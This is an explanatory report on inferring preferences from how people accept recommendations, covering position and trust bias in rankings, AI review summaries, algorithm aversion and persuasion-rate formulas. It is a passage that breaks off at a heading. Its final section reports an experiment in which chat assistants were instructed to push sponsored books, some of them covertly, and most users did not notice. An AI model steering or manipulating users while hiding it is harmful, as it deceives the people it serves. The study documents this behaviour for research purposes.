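Order affected which result students chose. They clicked on the first result more often than the second both with and without the swap, even when the second was better. Quality also mattered, since they chose the second result more often when it was the better one. The experiment was small, with usable eye-tracking data from only 16 students.

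Whether students clicked on a result also depended on how relevant the other results were. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students clicked on results that were less relevant on average. Similarly, a phone plan could gain customers because the plans around it got worse.

Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the order of results on a major search engine and compared four explanations for the change in clicks. For the top few positions, the best explanation was that people read from the top and leave as soon as they see a worthwhile result, much as the person Salant and Rubinstein describe stops at the first item that passes a threshold.

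If customers read a list of phone plans this way, each plan's acceptance rate depends on the plans above it. Suppose plan B is second and is good enough for half the customers who reach it. If the plan above it satisfies 60% of customers, 40% reach plan B and 20% choose it. If the company replaces the top plan with one that satisfies only 20%, then 80% reach plan B and 40% choose it. Plan B's acceptance rate doubles, although the plan and the customers are the same.

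### Hotels in random order

The travel site Expedia normally lists the hotels it expects customers to like near the top, so we cannot tell from its ordinary records how much of a hotel's success comes from its position. But in about a third of the 166,036 searches that Ursu (2018) analysed in *The Power of Rankings*, Expedia listed the hotels in random order.

In the random lists, the odds of a click were about 2.7 times as high for a hotel in first place as for one in tenth, according to estimates in Ursu's online appendix. But customers who clicked on a hotel were about equally likely to book it whatever its position. About 7% of clicks in this sample led to a booking. In a 2016 dissertation with the same title, Ursu estimated that this share was almost identical for the top five places and for places below the twentieth, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

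In Expedia's usual order, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. Results from the random lists suggest that the top hotels got more bookings per click because Expedia had put better-matching hotels higher. Without those results, someone might conclude that a high place persuades people even after they have examined a hotel.

Ursu also tested whether customers skipped lower hotels because they expected them to be worse. Expedia often inserted advertisements for unnamed, discounted hotels. The advertisements pushed the hotels below them down the page without changing their order. Customers clicked less on hotels that an advertisement had pushed down. Ursu concludes that people skip lower hotels because looking further takes effort. This conclusion assumes customers judge a hotel by its order among the others, not by how far down the page it is.

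The effort seems small. The published estimate of the average position effect is $1.92, while the average room cost about $160 a night. Earlier studies without random ordering produced estimates as high as $35.

The data cover only searches with at least one click, so the results may not apply to people who looked at the list and left. Only 7% of the searches had two or more clicks. A booking therefore suggests that a customer liked the hotel after reading about it, but not that she had compared it closely with the others.

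Trust in the order may matter less for hotels than for search results because a hotel's page has pictures and reviews, and the customer is about to spend money. When an assistant lets people accept a plan straight from a list, their acceptance is more like the students' clicks on Google than a hotel booking.

### Correcting for how often people look

Researchers have developed ways to correct clicks for position. The standard model, which Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, assumes that people click on an option if they look at it and want it, and not otherwise:

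chance of a click = chance of being seen × chance of being wanted if seen

In this model, an option's position alone determines how likely people are to see it and has no effect on how likely they are to want it. Dividing the click rate by the chance of being seen therefore gives the share of people who would want the option if they saw it. These invented figures show how the correction can reverse a ranking.

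| | Plan A, in first place | Plan B, in fifth place |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who click on it | 30% | 10% |
| Customers who see it | 100% | 25% |
| Corrected score | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Plan A gets three times as many clicks, but customers who see plan B are more likely to want it.

The result depends heavily on how likely customers are to see each place in the list. If a third of customers saw the fifth place, the plans would tie, and if half did, plan B would score only 0.20. Dividing by those likelihoods also magnifies random variation in the clicks. If the company had shown the list to only 100 customers, ten clicks on plan B would be consistent with a true score anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.64.

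The company can estimate the viewing chances by swapping positions at random. Suppose it shows plan B in first place to half of its customers and in fifth place to the other half, and 40% click on it in first place but only 10% in fifth. The plan is equally attractive to both groups, so under the standard model the difference must come from how many people saw it, which means people look at fifth place a quarter as often as first. The company can't learn the actual share of customers who look at each place from the swap, but the ratio is enough to compare plans.

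Moving a good plan from first place to fifth makes the list worse for the customers who see it. A less disruptive method swaps only neighbouring plans, measures how many looks each place gets relative to the one above it, and multiplies these ratios. If the second to fifth places get 80%, 70%, 70% and 64% as many looks, respectively, as the place above, the fifth gets about 25% as many as the first. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) developed a method that needs no disruptive swaps in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*.

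*Generalized Position-Based Model*, co-written by Amazon researchers, describes the standard model as still one of the two most widely used for evaluating rankings from past clicks, but warns of significant bias when the model's assumptions are wrong. They are wrong if people stop at the first plan that seems good enough, because the chance of seeing plan B then depends on the plans above it as well as its position.

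If clicks aren't corrected for position, the bias can grow. Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position* that systems trained on raw clicks often overestimate the value of prominent items and so show them even more, at the expense of better items lower down.

Something similar can happen with matters of taste. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment, Music Lab, in which people could download any of 48 unfamiliar songs. When people saw how often others had downloaded each song, success became more unequal and less predictable, especially when the site listed the songs in order of popularity. Songs with strong appeal of their own eventually recovered. The ordered list also showed people what others had chosen, so the result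 does not measure the effect of position alone.

### Correcting for trust in the top results

The students' clicks on Google cast doubt on the standard model's assumption that everyone who sees an option judges it correctly, wherever it is. Agarwal and colleagues therefore allow for people who click on a result they do not want because it is near the top, or pass over one they do want. When they applied this model to searches in Gmail and Google Drive, most errors were clicks on irrelevant results near the top. People judged relevant results fairly accurately even in lower places.

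Suppose everyone looks at the first plan in the list, and everyone who wants it clicks, along with one in eight of those who don't want it but trust the company's order. If 20% of customers want plan A and it is listed first, 30% will click on it, which is the 20% who want it plus an eighth of the remaining 80%. The click rate would then give plan A a score of 0.30, when its true score is 0.20.

Dividing by the viewing chance cannot remove these extra clicks, as Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) prove in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*. In the example, a plan that nobody wants would still get clicks from 12.5% of customers in first place, and no divisor turns 12.5% into zero. Their correction first subtracts the clicks that an unwanted option would get in the same place, and then divides:

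share who want the option = (click rate − click rate of an option nobody wants) ÷ (click rate of an option everybody wants − click rate of an option nobody wants)

For plan A, this is (0.30 − 0.125) ÷ (1 − 0.125) = 0.20. If position does not affect trust and nobody clicks on unwanted options, the formula reduces to dividing by the viewing chance.

Trust also distorts the swapping experiment. Suppose all customers look at the first place, a quarter look at the fifth, and nobody clicks in fifth place out of trust. Plan A, which 20% of customers want, would get clicks from 30% of customers in first place and 5% in fifth, a ratio of 6 to 1. Plan B, which 40% want, would get 47.5% and 10%, a ratio of nearly 5 to 1. The true ratio of looks is 4 to 1, so swapping either plan between the two places would make the fifth place seem less visible than it is.

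Agarwal and colleagues instead estimate trust from ordinary click records. They alternate between estimating which results people wanted and how position affected their clicks, until the estimates settle. *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) points out that this is circular, because estimating trust well requires a good estimate of what people want, which the correction is meant to find. The paper proposes a correction that does not depend on knowing what people want.

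Trusting the top result is often sensible, but when customers click on a plan because the company ranked it first, their clicks mostly reflect what the company already believed.

Joachims and colleagues propose a simpler method that uses only the clicks that go against the order. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, she probably saw both and preferred the third. In their first experiment, preferences inferred this way matched a judge's 81% of the time, while two judges agreed 90% of the time. The method avoids much of the problem of people trusting the ranking, because the person has passed over a result that the search engine ranked higher. But it can never show that someone prefers a higher result to a lower one. Agarwal and colleagues note that a system trained on such preferences tends to reverse the original list.

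### AI summaries that come first

Many shops and search engines now place an AI-written summary above reviews or search results. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. After the product description, they saw an AI summary of customer reviews and four actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by changing only the verdicts, and paired them with positive or negative reviews.

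People who read the summary before the reviews moved about 0.9 points in its direction, compared with about 0.4 points for people who read it after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first source they see, but only the summary clearly had more influence when it came first. This may instead be because a summary adds little once people have read detailed reviews, whereas they can still learn from the reviews after reading a summary.

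Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. The researchers' estimates imply that a negative summary in first place lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. The difference may arise partly because people who already liked a product from its description had little room to rate it higher. The altered summaries were also more one-sided than real ones, which probably increased their effect.

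Participants often failed to notice how much the summaries had affected them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The opposite mistake occurred in only about 5% of cases. A review can be helpful without being influential, for example by confirming an opinion. Still, a shop that asked customers what had convinced them would probably underestimate the effect of its own summary.

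An earlier experiment separated the effect of having a summary from that of its position on the page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about a disputed health topic, such as raw milk. Some pages also had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries used only information from the search results on the same page.

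Compared with pages that had no summary, summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes about 0.4 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries that stressed harms made them about 0.4 points less favourable. Putting the summary at the top instead of in the middle added 0.15 points to the effect of the benefit summaries and 0.26 to that of the harm summaries, though only the harm-summary difference was statistically significant on its own. Placement had no significant effect on what people said they would do or on their support for policies.

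The effect of placement may have been small because the summary was easy to notice in either place. Participants also could not click on any results, so the experiment could not show whether a summary at the top stops people from reading further. If it does, the summary affects their choices not only through its content but also by keeping them from reading other results.

### A chat that offers one answer

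Recommending a single plan is the extreme case of a position effect, because the customer sees no other options. Even if the order of products in a chat assistant's list has only a small effect, customers can't choose a product that was left out unless they ask.

Suppose that out of 100 customers, 20 like plan A best, 50 like plan B best and 30 like plan C best. All 100 prefer their favourite to their current plan, and 70, including the 20 who like plan A best, prefer plan A to their current plan. If the assistant offers only plan A, all 70 accept. If it offers all three plans and everyone reads about them, only 20 choose plan A. The 70 acceptances are evidence that those customers prefer plan A to their current plan, but 50 of them would prefer plan B or plan C.

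The standard correction cannot recover this information. Plans B and C have no clicks and no chance of being seen, so their scores would be zero divided by zero. The correction works only if every option has some chance of being seen, as Vardasbi and colleagues note. Comparing clicked results with skipped ones fails too, because the customer has skipped nothing.

Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020) adapted a method from econometrics to handle search results that users never saw. The method infers what people would think of an unseen option from their responses to the ones they did see. A phone company whose assistant always recommends plan A has no responses to the other plans, so it has to show plan B to some customers to learn how many would prefer it.

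## Does it matter whether advice comes from an AI, an expert or another person?

People may accept a recommendation from one source and refuse the same recommendation from another. In experiments, people on average respond to AI about as favourably as to an ordinary person and less favourably than to a human expert, but their responses differ greatly between tasks. They resist AI more when they think advice should fit their personal circumstances, as they probably do with much advice about their own tastes.

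Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more.

### The two findings that began the debate

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to predict how well business students had done, using details from their applications. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Those who saw or made predictions learned each student's true result. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's predictions for ten more students or on their own.

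The model was more accurate, and would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. Yet those who had watched it were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened in two studies where 1,446 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although human errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when 354 people chose between the model and another participant. Across all five studies, people who saw both the model and a human make predictions were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

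Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people in the larger airline study who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it ranked only six correctly. But lower expectations do not fully explain the refusals. Among people who thought the model would get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had watched it chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms for the same mistake.

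Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave everyone identical advice and varied only its stated source, which was either an algorithm or other people. The advice was an average of many people's estimates, so both descriptions were true.

| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
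| Songs' places in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 specialist researchers to predict the outcome of the third experiment, the researchers wrongly expected people to give the algorithm less weight on average.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Participants in the second paper never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the first paper who had not seen the model's record either preferred the model or were about evenly split. When they repeated the airline task without showing anyone that record, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgement.

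Experience also affects how much weight people give to advice. Seventy professionals in American national security gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or a person, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice. If a company's most knowledgeable customers reject its AI's suggestions, they might also reject a human adviser's.

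None of these experiments asked about participants' own preferences. Even the questions about songs and attraction were about what other people would like.

### Where people prefer AI and where they resist it

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis co-written by Jackson Lu of MIT, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. On average, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions were met and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise.

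Suppose half of customers would accept a plan from a human adviser, and willingness to accept follows a bell curve. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations in favour of AI would then raise acceptance to about 61%, and a shift of 0.50 against it would lower acceptance to about 31%.

According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for tasks such as fraud detection and sorting large data sets, but resist it for tasks such as therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation* tabulates the average for each combination of capability and need for personal treatment, leaving out eight outliers. Positive numbers mean that people favoured AI.

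| | Little need for personal treatment | Greater need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

A customer may believe that the assistant knows the tariffs better than any salesperson and still turn down the plan it recommends because she thinks her situation is unusual. If so, the AI label lowers acceptance most where the company is trying to learn about individual preferences.

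The framework predicts averages better than single cases. Even where it predicts a preference for AI, results vary enough that a new study could well find none. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated how much each task needed personal treatment and how capable people would consider AI at it, and participants in the original studies might have disagreed with those ratings. The studies date from 2000 to 2022, so they largely predate current chat assistants.

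Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 results. It averaged 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in later ones. People favoured human experts over AI by 0.27 but showed no preference between AI and people without expertise. This may help explain why Logg and colleagues found appreciation of algorithms, since most of their experiments compared the algorithm with ordinary participants.

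### Judging advice and acting on it

The source of advice may affect people's actions differently from their opinions. In *AI aversion or appreciation*, the preference for AI was weaker in studies that measured behaviour than in those that measured attitudes. If customers say they trust a company's AI more than its staff, the company should expect a smaller difference in how often they accept advice from each.

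The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people who only evaluated advice showed no significant preference between AI and human advice. People who had to decide whether to follow the advice preferred human advice, though less so when the decision had little personal relevance. For example, people rated health plans from AI as highly as those from humans when they did not have to act on them, but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human had recommended. A low acceptance rate for an AI's plans therefore doesn't show that customers think the plans are bad.

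Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, based on 943 results in marketing. Customers were more sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms than of human staff, but they chose them and bought from them much as they did with human staff.

The two results may be compatible. Gelbrich and colleagues separate intentions from behaviour. If many of the people who "had to decide" in the other meta-analysis were only saying what they would do, their reluctance might disappear when they actually chose. Until researchers settle this, a company cannot use a figure from the literature to correct its acceptance rate for the effect of the AI label.

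### Expert labels and claims of quality

Bailey and colleagues found that people give more weight to advisers who sound qualified. A title or a claim of accuracy can be useful evidence, but it can also raise acceptance without changing what people believe about the advice.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with customers at branches of a large German savings bank. The customers received money to invest in personal loans and made a first set of decisions. The researchers then randomly assigned them advice from an AI, advice from an AI and a banker who had the final say, or the same joint advice described only as the banker's. Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's, especially on riskier loans. Hiding the AI's part in the joint advice made no significant difference.

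The bankers had changed some of the AI's recommendations, so the advice differed as well as the label in the first comparison. But the changes did not make the advice better or worse on average, and a follow-up online experiment found no sign that people followed the joint advice because they thought it was better. People seem to have found a banker's involvement reassuring. Following the advice more closely left customers better off, but a bank that inferred their appetite for risk from their final portfolios would partly be measuring how reassured they felt.

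Claims that an AI is accurate also seem to reduce people's preference for humans, though less than they should. Zehnle and colleagues reported that people favoured humans by 0.53 standard deviations when the AI was described as worse, 0.23 when it was described as equally good, and a statistically insignificant 0.11 when it was described as better. These figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

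Logg and colleagues told some of 671 people that their advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one randomly chosen person among the 314. People gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's advice 0.24. According to the researchers, the best weights would have been 1 and 0.5. People therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the single person, but still undervalued it by much more.

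A claim of accuracy can also backfire once customers see results. Dietvorst and colleagues described their model as sophisticated and built by "thoughtful analysts", which may be one reason people expected so much of it.

Claims that advice is personal should raise acceptance most where people think AI overlooks what is unusual about them. Zehnle and colleagues provide only weak evidence for this. Aversion was 0.13 when the AI appeared to take account of people's uniqueness and 0.24 when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues found a clearer effect from clarifying questions, which raised acceptance even of recommendations that fitted badly.

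### Advice to act and advice to hold back

People may trust AI advice against an option more than AI advice in favour of it. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues used two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews to study experts who assess investments. AI advice against an investment significantly changed the experts' evaluations, but AI advice in favour did not. Human advice did not produce this asymmetry, so a general fear of losses cannot explain it.

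The experts thought AI could apply explicit criteria, such as financial figures, but doubted that it could use tacit knowledge, meaning judgement that is hard to write down. Financial figures may be enough to rule out an investment, but they are not enough to justify one.

The experts' response can be reasonable. Suppose an investment is good only if both the figures and the founders are sound, and each has an independent 50% chance of being so. The chance that the investment is good is then 25%. If an AI judges the figures perfectly but has no information about the founders, a "no" from it lowers that chance to zero. A "yes" raises it only to 50%, so the expert still has to assess the founders. The real experts did much the same. When the AI advised them to invest, they looked more closely at what they thought it had missed.

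A company that looked only at acceptance rates would see experts accept the AI's advice not to invest more often than its advice to invest, and might conclude that they were cautious investors. It might then tune the AI to recommend fewer investments, even though the experts' appetite for risk did not cause the difference. If the AI could judge founders well, the experts would also be rejecting good advice for a reason that no longer applied.

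### Refusing good advice because someone is watching

People sometimes reject an AI's advice because of how accepting it would look. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 Americans to identify 50 blurred images. After each first answer, they saw a recommendation from an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. They earned a $5 bonus if they got one randomly chosen image right, and using the AI affected their pay only by helping them do so.

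All participants had to join a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won. Half also knew that a researcher would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The researcher was a stranger, and the review did not affect their pay.

| | No review of AI use | Review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 44% | 39.5% |
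| Switched when the AI disagreed | 79% | 72% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so final accuracy seems to have dropped because people rejected good advice. Almog calculates that the answers people kept because of the review were right only about 25% of the time. People who expected a review were also more likely to feel uncomfortable about the call, and fewer of them strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI.

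Some participants may have thought the researcher wanted them to rely on their own judgement. Almog treats this sort of social pressure as part of what he was studying, and it resembles an employee's guess about what a manager wants. He notes that concern about image could also lead people to follow the AI, because a worker who never does may seem hostile to new technology. At work, colleagues and managers may have more influence than a stranger on a two-minute call.

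In an exploratory analysis, the review reduced AI use mainly among participants from ethnic minorities, while white participants showed no response. The groups were small, so the result needs replication. If it holds, a company comparing refusals between groups could mistake differences in how exposed people feel for differences in what they want.

### What a refusal shows

Refusals, like acceptances, can be misleading evidence of preference, even though refusing usually takes more effort than clicking "accept". A customer can refuse a plan she would have liked because she once saw the assistant make a mistake, believes that no machine could understand her circumstances, or does not want to look as if she needs its help.

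The stated source of advice affects how much we can infer about people's preferences when they accept or decline it. In an invented example, a company offers plan A to two similar groups of 100 customers, and the plan would suit 50 in each group. The company tells one group that an AI chose the plan and the other that a human expert did.

| | "Our AI chose this plan" | "Our expert chose this plan" |
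|---|---|---|
| Accept, and the plan suits them | 30 | 45 |
| Accept, but it does not suit them | 10 | 25 |
| Refuse, though it would suit them | 20 | 5 |
| Refuse, and it would not suit them | 40 | 25 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 70% |
| Acceptances that reflect a good fit | 75% | 64% |
| Refusals that reflect a poor fit | 67% | 83% |

The plan would suit 50% of customers, but the AI label pushes the acceptance rate below that figure and the expert label pushes it above. Still, an acceptance is better evidence that the plan suits a customer under the AI label, because the customer had to overcome some reluctance to accept. A refusal is better evidence that the plan doesn't suit a customer under the expert label, because the customer resisted the expert's authority.

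If the company pooled the two groups without recording which label each customer saw, it would find an acceptance rate of 55%, which is close to the truth only by luck. If the AI group were three times as large as the other, the pooled rate would be 47.5%, and the plan would seem less popular even though only the mix of labels had changed. A company that gradually replaces its human advisers with AI could see the same decline and wrongly conclude that its customers' tastes had changed.

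## What share of acceptances is due to persuasion?

When an assistant argues for an option, its arguments can account for more than half of the acceptances. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an eBook with help from an AI assistant that secretly promoted some titles. Of those who chose a promoted book after the assistant argued for it, about 56% would not have chosen a promoted book if the assistant had only listed those books first. This kind of estimate requires two similar groups of people, only one of which is given the arguments.

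### Two persuasion rates

Suppose the phone company shows a message recommending plan A to a random half of its customers. Let y1 be the share who choose plan A with the message and y0 the share who choose it without. Two rates describe the effect:

persuasion rate = (y1 − y0) ÷ (1 − y0)

reverse persuasion rate = (y1 − y0) ÷ y1

The persuasion rate is the share of customers who chose plan A because of the message, among those who would not have chosen it otherwise. The reverse persuasion rate is the share who would not have chosen plan A without the message, among those who chose it after the message. If 33% choose plan A without the message and 60% with it, the message adds 27 customers per 100. The persuasion rate is then 27 out of 67, or about 40%, and the reverse persuasion rate is 27 out of 60, or 45%.

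A company that wants to know what share of its acceptances its message caused needs the reverse rate, because it has the acceptances on record. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, point out that the ordinary persuasion rate describes a group nobody can observe. Once customers have seen the message, the company cannot tell which of them would have refused without it.

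The two rates can be far apart, as these invented figures show.

| | Choose it without the message | Choose it with the message | Persuasion rate | Reverse persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular plan | 90% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Obscure plan | 1% | 2% | 1% | 50% |

The message for the popular plan persuades half of the people who would otherwise have declined it, but nearly all of the plan's customers would have chosen it anyway. The message for the obscure plan persuades very few people, but they make up half of the plan's customers. An assistant that rarely persuades anyone can therefore still be responsible for many of the acceptances that a company takes as evidence of preference.

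In a 1920s experiment described in *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a researcher sent thousands of people a card reminding them to register to vote. Of those who got the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of those who did not get it. The persuasion rate was 13%. The reverse rate works out at 21%, which means the card caused about a fifth of the registrations among people who got it.

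The reverse persuasion rate is the same quantity that the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls the "probability of necessity", as Jun and Lee note. It is the probability that an event would not have happened without a certain cause, given that both the cause and the event occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, explain that epidemiologists want this number when they ask how many cases of a disease are due to an exposure, and that lawsuits often turn on it. The formula can also be written as

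reverse persuasion rate = 1 − 1 ÷ (y1 ÷ y0)

so it passes 50% when the message more than doubles the share who choose the option. Courts have often held a defendant responsible when an exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease, on the ground that the exposure was then "more probable than not" the cause. By the same standard, if a message more than doubles the uptake of plan A, any one acceptance is more likely than not due to the message. The company still cannot tell which acceptances those are.

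### When a message puts some people off

The formulas are exact only if the message never turns away someone who would otherwise have accepted. Suppose it leads 35 of every 100 customers to accept and puts off eight others who would have taken plan A. Uptake still rises from 33% to 60%, and the company calculates a reverse rate of 45%. But the message produced 35 of the 60 acceptances, or 58%. The company can't distinguish the eight customers who were put off from the others who refused.

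The calculated rate is therefore a lower bound. Tian and Pearl also derive an upper bound, which is 100% in this example. The two averages alone are consistent with the message having put off all 33 customers who would have accepted without it and won over 60 of the other 67, though nobody would expect that.

AI recommendations probably do put some people off, since many customers dislike taking advice from a machine. The company can raise the lower bound by looking at groups separately. Suppose that, for every 100 customers overall, the message adds 31 acceptances among those who trust assistants and removes four among those who do not. The overall rise is still 27, but at least 31 of the 60 acceptances, or 52%, must be due to the message.

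### When only some people see the message

Many customers who could open an assistant never do. To allow for this, DellaVigna and Gentzkow divide by the difference in how many people received the message:

persuasion rate = (difference in uptake ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ (1 − y0)

In their example, a campaign mails reminders to vote, and turnout in the targeted group is one percentage point higher than elsewhere. If only 10% of the group received a reminder and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is (0.01 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 0.2, or 50%. The experiments they survey had persuasion rates of 4% to 7% for extra clothing catalogues, about 16% for one door-to-door campaign to get people to vote, and 1% for mailed cards in the same election.

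*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2022) shows that this common measure often overstates how many people a message persuades. Its first part describes only the people who see the message when they have the chance, while 1 − y0 describes everyone, and the two groups may be very different.

Suppose the phone company offers its assistant to a random half of its customers, and half of that group opens it. Customers who open it tend to be undecided, and only 20% of them would have taken plan A without it, compared with 80% of the rest. The assistant raises uptake among those who open it to 90%. Overall uptake is then 85% with the offer and 50% without it, and the usual formula gives a persuasion rate of (0.35 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 140%. The true rate among customers who opened the assistant is (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 88%.

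Impossible figures like 140% occur in published research. Jun and Lee recalculated the results of an experiment that gave Chinese students access to uncensored internet. Six of its 11 persuasion rates were above 100%. The usual measure gave 169% for getting information from foreign websites. Their own estimate was 70% for students who used the access because they had been offered it, and between 56% and 77% for students in general. They also found that the data from the door-to-door campaign are consistent with a persuasion rate anywhere from 4% to 100% in the whole population, because most voters never spoke to a canvasser.

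The simple formula is right when everyone assigned to the message receives it and nobody rejects the advice because of it. A company can meet the first condition by varying what the assistant tells customers who have already opened it.

Comparing customers who opened the assistant with those who did not is even more misleading, because customers chose whether to open it. Suppose half of the customers open it and 70% of them take plan A, while only 20% of the others do. Treating these shares as y1 and y0 gives a reverse rate of 71%. Now suppose the company removes the assistant for a random sample of customers, and 35% of them take plan A. In every 100 of these customers, the 50 who would not have opened the assistant produce 10 acceptances, and the 50 who would have opened it produce the other 25. With the assistant, that second group would produce 35 acceptances, so the assistant accounts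 for only 10 of these 35, or 29%. Tian and Pearl give a general formula for combining records and experiments in this way. The formula also assumes that the message puts nobody off.

### An assistant that promoted books at random

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each person chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 well-rated titles, expecting to receive it after the study. The researchers secretly designated as "sponsored" a random fifth of the books each person saw. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

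One group used an ordinary search page with the promoted books at the top. The other four groups used a chat assistant that displayed five books at a time, with the promoted one first. In one chat group, the books kept their neutral catalogue descriptions. In the other three, the assistant wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to steer people strongly towards the promoted book. One of these three groups also saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them. In another, the assistant also had instructions to hide what it was doing. Participants in the chat groups used one of five models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

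Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score is the average across people.

| | Chose a promoted book | Noticed any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, promoted books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
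| Chat, promoted books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat that argued for them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat that argued, with label and warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat that argued covertly | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Position alone made little difference. The result for search was not significantly above 20%, and the chat that only placed promoted books first did not differ significantly from search. The arguments had a much larger effect.

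The best comparison for the arguing chat is the chat that only placed promoted books first, because the interface and the order were the same:

persuasion rate = (61.2 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8) = 47%

reverse persuasion rate = (61.2 − 26.8) ÷ 61.2 = 56%

The arguments led nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unpromoted book to choose a promoted one. Of the 247 people who chose a promoted book in the group that was given arguments, about 139 (56%) would not have done so without them. Allowing for sampling error, that share is between roughly 48% and 63%.

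The 56% is probably too low. If three in every 100 people would have taken a promoted book but were put off by the sales talk, the true figure would be 61%. The calculation also leaves out people whom the assistant moved from one promoted book to another. A bookseller trying to learn which titles a reader likes would want to count them too.

The result also depends on the comparison. The reverse rate for the arguing chat is 63% when compared with the search page, but that figure includes any effect of switching from search to chat. The reverse rate is 52% for the chat with the label and 34% for the covert one when compared with the chat that only placed promoted books first. These two figures are less reliable because the researchers ran those groups about two weeks later with newly recruited participants.

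Salvi and colleagues conclude that "Sponsored" labels do not protect people well. More than half of the participants who saw the labels still chose a promoted book. However, the experiment was not precise enough to rule out an effect. The 5.7-point drop could be due to chance, but the true reduction could also be as large as about 15 points.

Most people did not notice the promotion. When those who noticed bias in the arguing chat named the books it favoured, 80% of the books they named were promoted. Even among people shown a label and a warning, only 40% reported bias, though some of the others may have seen the labels but not thought of open advertising as bias. People in the covert group reported bias about as often as those in the groups where the assistant or search page only placed promoted books first. A company could not rely on complaints to find out that its assistant was steering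 customers.

### How the assistant changed people's choices

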